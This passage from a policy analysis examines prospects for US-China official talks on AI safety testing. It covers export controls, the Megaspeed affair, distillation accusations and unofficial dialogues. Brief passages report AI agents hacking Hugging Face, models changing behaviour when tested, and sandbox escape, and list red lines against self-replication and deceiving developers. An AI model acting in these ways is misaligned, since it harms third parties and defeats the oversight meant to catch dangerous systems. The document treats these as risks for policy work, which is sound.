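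Officials may struggle to tell which details are sensitive. For example, a CAISI official might see nothing wrong with mentioning how long a test took to run, while an engineer might realize that this reveals something about the model's design. Singer therefore wants the US government to work closely with the companies that build frontier models, so that the talks don't accidentally reveal national security information or the companies' intellectual property.

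Kimmel suggests that Washington ask for public comments before the talks, as it did for the US-China Board of Trade. Among other things, commenters could identify best practices that industry already supports and both governments could endorse.

Singer acknowledges that companies have their own interests. A developer might call a method secret because it is embarrassingly weak, or favor a reporting format that makes its models look safe. So it makes sense for companies to flag what they think is sensitive and for the government to decide. China would need a similar arrangement, because many of the people who know how its models behave work at companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot.

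### Permissive action links

The best-known precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival dates from the early 1960s, when the United States shared the basic designs of permissive action links, which are locks for nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. The earliest American versions included three-digit mechanical combination locks, and later ones had four digits so that two people could each know half the code.

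Bucknall and colleagues point out that sharing was safe mainly because the early devices were simple. A combination lock reveals very little about how to build the bomb it secures, and the Soviet Union already had bombs.

The timing mattered too. Engineers realized that the early locks were fairly easy to bypass, so they put later versions deep inside the weapon and designed some to disable it after too many wrong codes. Explaining one of these later locks in detail would have meant explaining part of the warhead. The lesson for AI is to share methods that testers can describe without describing the model, such as a rule for recording attempts, rather than techniques that depend on a particular model's design.

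According to RAND, earlier personal contact between American and Soviet experts also contributed to the success, while a lack of it hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favor sharing. This supports starting with easy subjects, even if they achieve little at first.

The comparison fails in several ways. Some AI safety methods make models more capable, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. RAND gives the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers pursue it largely to make AI safer, but in a few cases it has inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially valuable to Chinese developers who can't buy the best chips.

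A lock also prevents a detonation by itself, whereas an evaluation only provides information. If a Chinese company learns from an American method that its model can help someone attack a hospital, the company still has to decide to delay the release or add safeguards. The American side would have to trust it to do so.

Better safety can encourage people to take more risks. American officials decided against sharing the locks with Pakistan partly because they feared Pakistan would feel safe enough to keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND sees a similar danger in AI, since a military might put a somewhat safer but still unreliable system in charge of something important. This objection is weaker for sharing tests than for sharing methods that make models more reliable, because a good test can also show that a model isn't ready.

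Finally, governments kept nuclear weapons in their own custody, while private companies build most frontier models. Locks also stayed on the weapons, but users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for locked nuclear weapons, because it is the developer's last chance to keep a dangerous model from spreading.

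## What stands in the way of official dialogue?

Officials need to keep meeting as well as find something safe to share. Restrictions on chips have caused the most trouble so far. The United States wants to discuss AI safety while limiting China's access to the chips that AI needs, and China can bring up those limits at any meeting, even if they are not on the agenda.

### Export controls

The United States has both tightened and loosened its limits on chip sales to China. After the bans of 2022 and 2023, the Trump administration allowed limited sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, in January 2026. The rules gave the US government a share of the revenue and sent the chips through the United States for testing. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), these terms made China more worried about tampering and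 hidden backdoors. During the May summit, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in total. Nvidia had delivered none by late May.

It is unclear how much China still wants the US to loosen its chip export controls. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concludes that Beijing no longer treats this as a top priority, and notes that China has itself been restricting imports of American chips. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) also describes the issue as less urgent for Beijing. But Roytburg lists looser controls among Xi's top requests in September.

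These accounts are compatible if China still wants the controls lifted but won't give up much for permission to buy second-tier chips. AsiaOne reports that in November Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200. Chinese companies have domestic alternatives, which made up more than 41% of China's AI accelerator shipments in 2025, according to Fudan University.

The controls may therefore be a weaker obstacle than they were in Geneva. Still, the Fudan analysis calls chips the easiest test to verify of both sides' sincerity about AI dialogue. Chinese officials can easily see which chips the Americans will sell, but not whether they are sincere about shared dangers.

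### Chips for safety

In the obvious trade, known as "chips for safety", the United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. Singer thinks Washington should reject any such deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. He also thinks a grand bargain that ends much of the competition over AI is neither realistic nor desirable.

Singer doesn't spell out his reasons, but his case for dialogue suggests one. He argues that managing extreme risks is in both countries' interest, so the United States shouldn't have to offer China anything in return for doing it. Such an offer could even backfire by giving China a reason to delay safety measures it might otherwise adopt for its own sake.

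The bargain is also hard to enforce. Suppose the United States sold China 100,000 advanced chips in return for a promise to test every frontier model for help with biological weapons. China could stop testing after a month, or test carelessly, without Washington finding out, and the United States couldn't take back the chips, which would keep working for years. China would take a risk too, because a later American president could cancel the next shipment after Chinese laboratories had changed how they worked.

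The best argument for the deal is that chips are among the few things the United States has that China wants, and that promises without an incentive may be empty. Renting out the chips would be less risky than selling them, because the United States could cut off a customer who broke the terms. But American policy on renting has become stricter.

### The restrictions of November 16, 2026

Chinese companies that can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in overseas data centers, such as those in Malaysia. On November 16 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. Exporters now need licenses to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and companies with sales under way have 90 days to get them (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Overseas data centers that serve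 companies from China and certain other countries must identify who is using the chips. The department issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

The rule makes the AI talks awkward because of who wrote it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Commerce Department to issue it. Bessent runs the Treasury and leads the American side of the talks. The text also states that the rule will make it harder for companies based in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. Chinese officials preparing for the next round would therefore expect to discuss shared risks with a department that had just helped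 write new limits on Chinese AI.

China objected the next day. Its Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry, which had announced the AI talks in September, threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

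Xi still met Trump two days later, and China's readout included a call for more coordination on AI safety, so a new restriction doesn't automatically end the dialogue. The two governments haven't announced the round they had planned for November, but there is no evidence that the chip rule delayed it.

Experts disagree about whether tighter controls help safety talks. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes a worry that competitive pressure could make both governments reluctant to regulate AI "for fear of falling behind", which is a reason to want a comfortable American lead. Other experts fear that tighter controls will antagonize China and put the dialogue at risk. Both could be right, but controls slow Chinese developers over years, while an angry government can cancel a meeting within a day. Issuing the rule a few weeks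 after the summit would have restricted China almost as much and offended it less.

### The Nvidia affair

The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company with Chinese customers. Its former leader, Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang, reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia. American investigators are looking into whether Megaspeed illegally diverted some of the chips to China, and US policymakers are examining whether Alice Huang worked for the Chinese government. Beijing calls the spying allegation "purely unsubstantiated and directed at smearing China", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as Nvidia CEO*.

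Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), left the company on November 12 because of scrutiny of his ties to her. The board brought him back 11 days later, citing assurances from senior US officials, according to *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* (Tatlow, 2026). Trump had called in to a board meeting to argue for his return, according to a Semafor report cited in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman).

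Huang told Congress on December 1 that he didn't believe he had given her sensitive data and that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, according to Stanciuc's *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) complains that he couldn't recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that the committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". The United States had blacklisted Megaspeed by late November, and the company now needs a special license to do business in the country, according to *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026).

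Bessent confirmed after Trump's meeting with Xi that the affair hadn't come up. American officials had said beforehand that Trump wouldn't raise it. Ker Gibbs, a former head of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, had predicted that the affair would "be in the room" anyway, according to Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*.

The affair may harm the dialogue more in Washington than in Beijing. Bessent publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. Tang reports that Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. The department answered that it had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Bessent can promise China an exchange of testing practices, but he needs Lutnick's staff to carry it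 out, because CAISI, the American testing body, is part of the Commerce Department.

Bessent has since played down the dispute, which does not concern safety tests, but it could still make officials and company engineers more nervous about contact with Chinese counterparts. A formal meeting with an agreed agenda is the safest kind of contact for them, because their own government knows who attended and why.

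### Accusations of copying

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of using distillation to copy American models without permission. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The technique is standard, and companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models.

The White House's science office made the accusation in a memo before the May summit. On September 8, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) made it more specific, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used proxies known as "transfer stations" to get around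 geographic blocks, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and automatically switched routes when an American company cut them off.

The agencies add that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker charge than saying Beijing ordered it. China calls the accusation "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

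The companies that would have to help with an exchange are on opposite sides of the dispute. Z.ai and Concordia AI wrote the framework for releasing open-weight models, and Moonshot makes Kimi K3, which CAISI has tested. The alleged victims include the developers that Singer wants the US government to consult. They have a practical reason to be careful, because red-teamers and distillers both send a model large numbers of carefully designed prompts to see how it reasons. An American company that explains how it gets the most out of its models might also show others how to copy them.

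However, the accusation strengthens the case for better Chinese tests. If Chinese developers have copied the abilities of American models, they may have copied dangerous ones, and several of these developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The agencies' complaint is a good reason to keep prompts and techniques out of the exchange, but advice on how to record attempts or spot cheating would do little to help anyone distill a model.

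The dispute hasn't stopped the talks so far. Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York 12 days after the advisory came out. George Chen, a partner at the consulting firm The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that later meetings could take up distillation, but that the talks would become substantive only after the two sides had built some trust.

### Dialogue as leverage

A government can punish the other side by refusing to talk. This costs less than a tariff and works best when the other side wants the talks more.

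Isaac Kardon explains in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) that Beijing has historically cut off military contacts to show displeasure about something else, then offered to resume them as a "concession". It suspended them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. At Woodside in November 2023, the two sides agreed to restore talks on defense policy, consultations on safety at sea, and telephone links between commanders, none of which was new.

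In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting on AI, China suspended arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

The AI dialogue could go the same way. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a report from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) warns that China might call US arms sales to Taiwan a breach of the "constructive strategic stability" agreed in May and retaliate. He also imagines China asking Washington to delay those sales in exchange for meetings with Chinese officials. Washington could use the AI talks as leverage too, especially since they are attached to the trade consultations.

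The incident channel would suffer most, because the two countries will need it most when relations are bad. Lim and Kok write that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Kardon called it "a heroic assumption, given past practice" that the Chinese military would answer the phone in a crisis.

Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar, gives the most hopeful reply. He told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires the two countries to admit that they share vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first. This is a good reason to set one up, though it doesn't show that the system would survive a crisis over Taiwan. China did suspend the arms control talks, but Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons four months later, so losing one channel doesn't have to stop all progress.

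Keeping the AI exchange routine would also protect it. Beijing can gain leverage by withholding a summit on AI. It would gain much less by cancelling a monthly call in which testers compare reporting forms, so officials might let the calls continue during a dispute.

### Changing counterparts

Even when both governments want to talk, they may send people who can't achieve much. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie scholar of Chinese AI policy, wrote in 2023 that Chinese ministries favored different approaches to AI and that the leadership had sent mixed messages about which would represent China abroad. The Cyberspace Administration had written the domestic rules and led the drafting of the Global AI Governance Initiative, but the Ministry of Science and Technology led the delegation to that year's AI safety summit in Britain. The Foreign Ministry then led in Geneva, and economic officials took over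 in 2026.

The American side has changed too. Biden's negotiators left office in January 2025. In March 2026, David Sacks gave up his post as Trump's chief adviser on AI and became co-chair of an advisory council. Fudan University cites his departure as one reason Bessent became the main American voice on the subject.

Turnover among delegates is particularly harmful to an exchange about testing, because test scores depend heavily on details such as how many attempts the model was allowed. If both delegations have changed by the next meeting, there may be nobody present who remembers those details.

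The officials' high rank partly makes up for this. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, argues that a "green light from the top in China" lets everyone else start talking, according to China Daily. Bessent and He can give that approval and order their agencies to send technical staff. It would still be sensible to keep the same testers on both delegations when the politicians change, and to write down what each side meant. At the same Brookings event, Sheehan said that turning the next round into "a structured ongoing dialogue" would be a meaningful result in itself.

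### Claims that are hard to check

Arms control works partly because countries can count each other's missiles. James Andrew Lewis, an American who has negotiated with China, was asked at the event whether arms control was a suitable model for AI and replied, "The short answer is no." One of his reasons was a lack of the data such negotiations need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

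The Megaspeed case shows how hard it can be to track even physical objects. The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and its agents inspected sites with Singapore's police in 2025. In November 2026 American and Malaysian officials were still investigating, and Singapore suspected that some servers had left Malaysia. Models are harder to track than servers, because a laboratory can copy a model quickly and outsiders can't see what the laboratory has trained.

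An announcement that a model has passed its tests may therefore tell the other government very little. Suppose one in five new models is dangerous. A government always announces a pass when its model is safe, but it also announces one for 80% of its dangerous models, to avoid embarrassment or delay. After hearing of a pass, the other government should lower its estimate of the danger only from 20% to about 17%, because 0.16 ÷ (0.80 + 0.16) ≈ 0.17. If inspections reduced the false announcements to 10% of dangerous models, the estimate would fall to about 2%. (These numbers are invented.)

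Exchanging methods avoids much of this problem, because the recipient can try a method without trusting the person who suggested it. If Chinese testers describe a way to stop a model from noticing it is being tested, American testers can run it on an open-weight model and see whether it works.

Sheehan has recommended this approach since before the Geneva talks. In 2023 he advised Washington to seek exchanges of best practices ahead of binding agreements, since each country's own regulations would matter more than anything the two signed together. In October 2026 he suggested exchanges on three technical problems: loss of control, models that change their behavior during tests, and sandboxes (sealed test environments) that a model can't escape. Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which each side would start by sharing limited information about incidents, including information that is already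 public. A government couldn't use either idea to find out what its rival is hiding, so both suit the early stages of a dialogue better than enforcing a treaty.

### Domestic politics

"The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us," Bessent said in June 2026. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that he ranked this above concerns about safety or jobs. An official who believes this will be wary of any safety measure that slows American companies down, and will have to explain at home why he shared anything useful with China.

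If Bessent is also right that China talks only because the United States is ahead, dialogue will become harder to sustain as China catches up. Yet that is when the two countries will have equally dangerous models and the most to discuss.

Congress is pushing for tighter chip controls. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licenses for chip sales to China, having the Commerce Department track chips, and making allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions. Lawmakers from both parties are investigating whether restricted chips reached China. Given this push, few lawmakers would gain anything by defending talks with Beijing.

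Domestic politics in China is harder to observe. Trivium describes Beijing as "hellbent" on technological self-reliance, a goal that makes relying on American methods unattractive even when they are good. A Chinese official who adopted an American test might also appear to accept Bessent's aim of spreading "U.S. values". Damien Ma of Carnegie China expects domestic politics to influence Beijing's behavior more than usual as the Communist Party prepares for a political transition in 2027.

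MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, calls the dialogue an "off-ramp" from an escalating conflict that both sides should want to leave. That is unlikely to persuade a politician who wants to win it, but an argument from self-interest might do better. Americans who distrust China have good reason to want Chinese models tested properly, since criminals can download them and use them against American targets.

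### The American case against talking

American skeptics can make a serious case that talks are a mistake. Beijing gains status as soon as talks begin. The Fudan analysis supports this, since it presents Bessent's remarks in May as the first public American acknowledgment that China is a peer competitor. China might also learn something useful from the talks, which is a worry because American agencies have just accused six of its leading developers of systematically extracting American know-how.

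The skeptics' best argument is that any restraint would bind the United States more than China. Suppose both governments agreed that developers must delay a model that fails a certain test. If an American company broke the rule, employees, journalists or members of Congress might well expose it. A Chinese company would have much less fear of exposure, so the United States might slow down while China carried on. Harding, writing about US-China relations in general, accuses China of industrial espionage and chip smuggling and finds its call to "honor our words" ironic.

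This argument is persuasive against a mutual slowdown without inspections, but much less so against an exchange of testing practices, which doesn't require anyone to delay anything. Trump and Xi have already exchanged state visits this year, so a meeting between testers would confer little additional status. The risk of leaks depends on what the Americans choose to share, and they can leave out the sensitive methods.

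A modest exchange could create pressure for bigger commitments, as skeptics might object, but Washington would have to approve each of those separately and could refuse.

### The Chinese case against talking

Chinese skeptics believe that American talk of safety serves to contain China, and they can point to American actions and statements in support. The Treasury, which leads the AI talks, also wrote a rule meant to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips. Anthropic, one of the American companies most vocal about the dangers of AI, warned of loopholes in the export controls in a report published during the May summit. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay in which he called for a slowdown and also said a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger". A Chinese reader could conclude that Americans worry about dangerous AI mostly when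 China develops it. Chen told Lim and Kok that China sees Washington's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem.

The Americans can't fully answer this objection, because many of them do want both safety and a lasting lead. But their mixed motives don't mean the dangers are invented. Amodei wanted to slow down American companies too, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's. Exchanging methods also wouldn't limit what China builds, and China could ignore any advice it didn't like.

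American officials could make their case more credible by first explaining how OpenAI's tests failed to predict what its agents would do. This would give China useful information and show that the talks aren't only about Chinese models.

### Unofficial dialogues

Scholars and scientists can keep talking when officials stop. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), American participants Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman draw on seven years of these meetings, a period that included the suspension of military contacts and the long gap after the Geneva talks. They discuss shared worries about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks, which the two governments are only beginning to talk about.

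The Brookings-Tsinghua talks produced a shared glossary of AI terms. It addresses the kind of confusion that Shanahan, the retired general, described over the meaning of "lethal autonomous weapons". Officials could use the glossary without revealing anything.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have aimed higher. They bring together prominent scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, and have issued a statement after each of their main meetings:

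- **Beijing, March 2024:** The scientists proposed red lines for AI systems. No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about any of this.
- **Venice, September 2024:** They called for international plans for AI emergencies, for developers to demonstrate that their systems are safe, and for independent research on verification.
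- **Shanghai, July 2025:** They asked governments to require safety assurances from developers and to agree on red lines that other countries can verify.

The evidence that governments have taken any of this up is weak. The most direct claim of influence, quoted in DefenseScoop, is that AI wouldn't have been on the Woodside agenda without unofficial talks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the Chinese government backs, later adopted red lines on several of the same dangers, but its framework could have drawn on many sources. Neither government has adopted the scientists' red lines as policy, and the September agreement to discuss "risks and benefits" is far vaguer than anything the scientists signed.

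Participants in unofficial talks can't order a company to test its models or a ministry to respond to a call. Chan stresses that an official dialogue matters because it brings "buy-in from Beijing". But unofficial groups can more easily involve companies. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system lacked private-sector involvement, although companies will usually be the first to know about an incident. Testers from American and Chinese laboratories could meet unofficially, try out a common reporting form on an open-weight model, and give both governments a working version.
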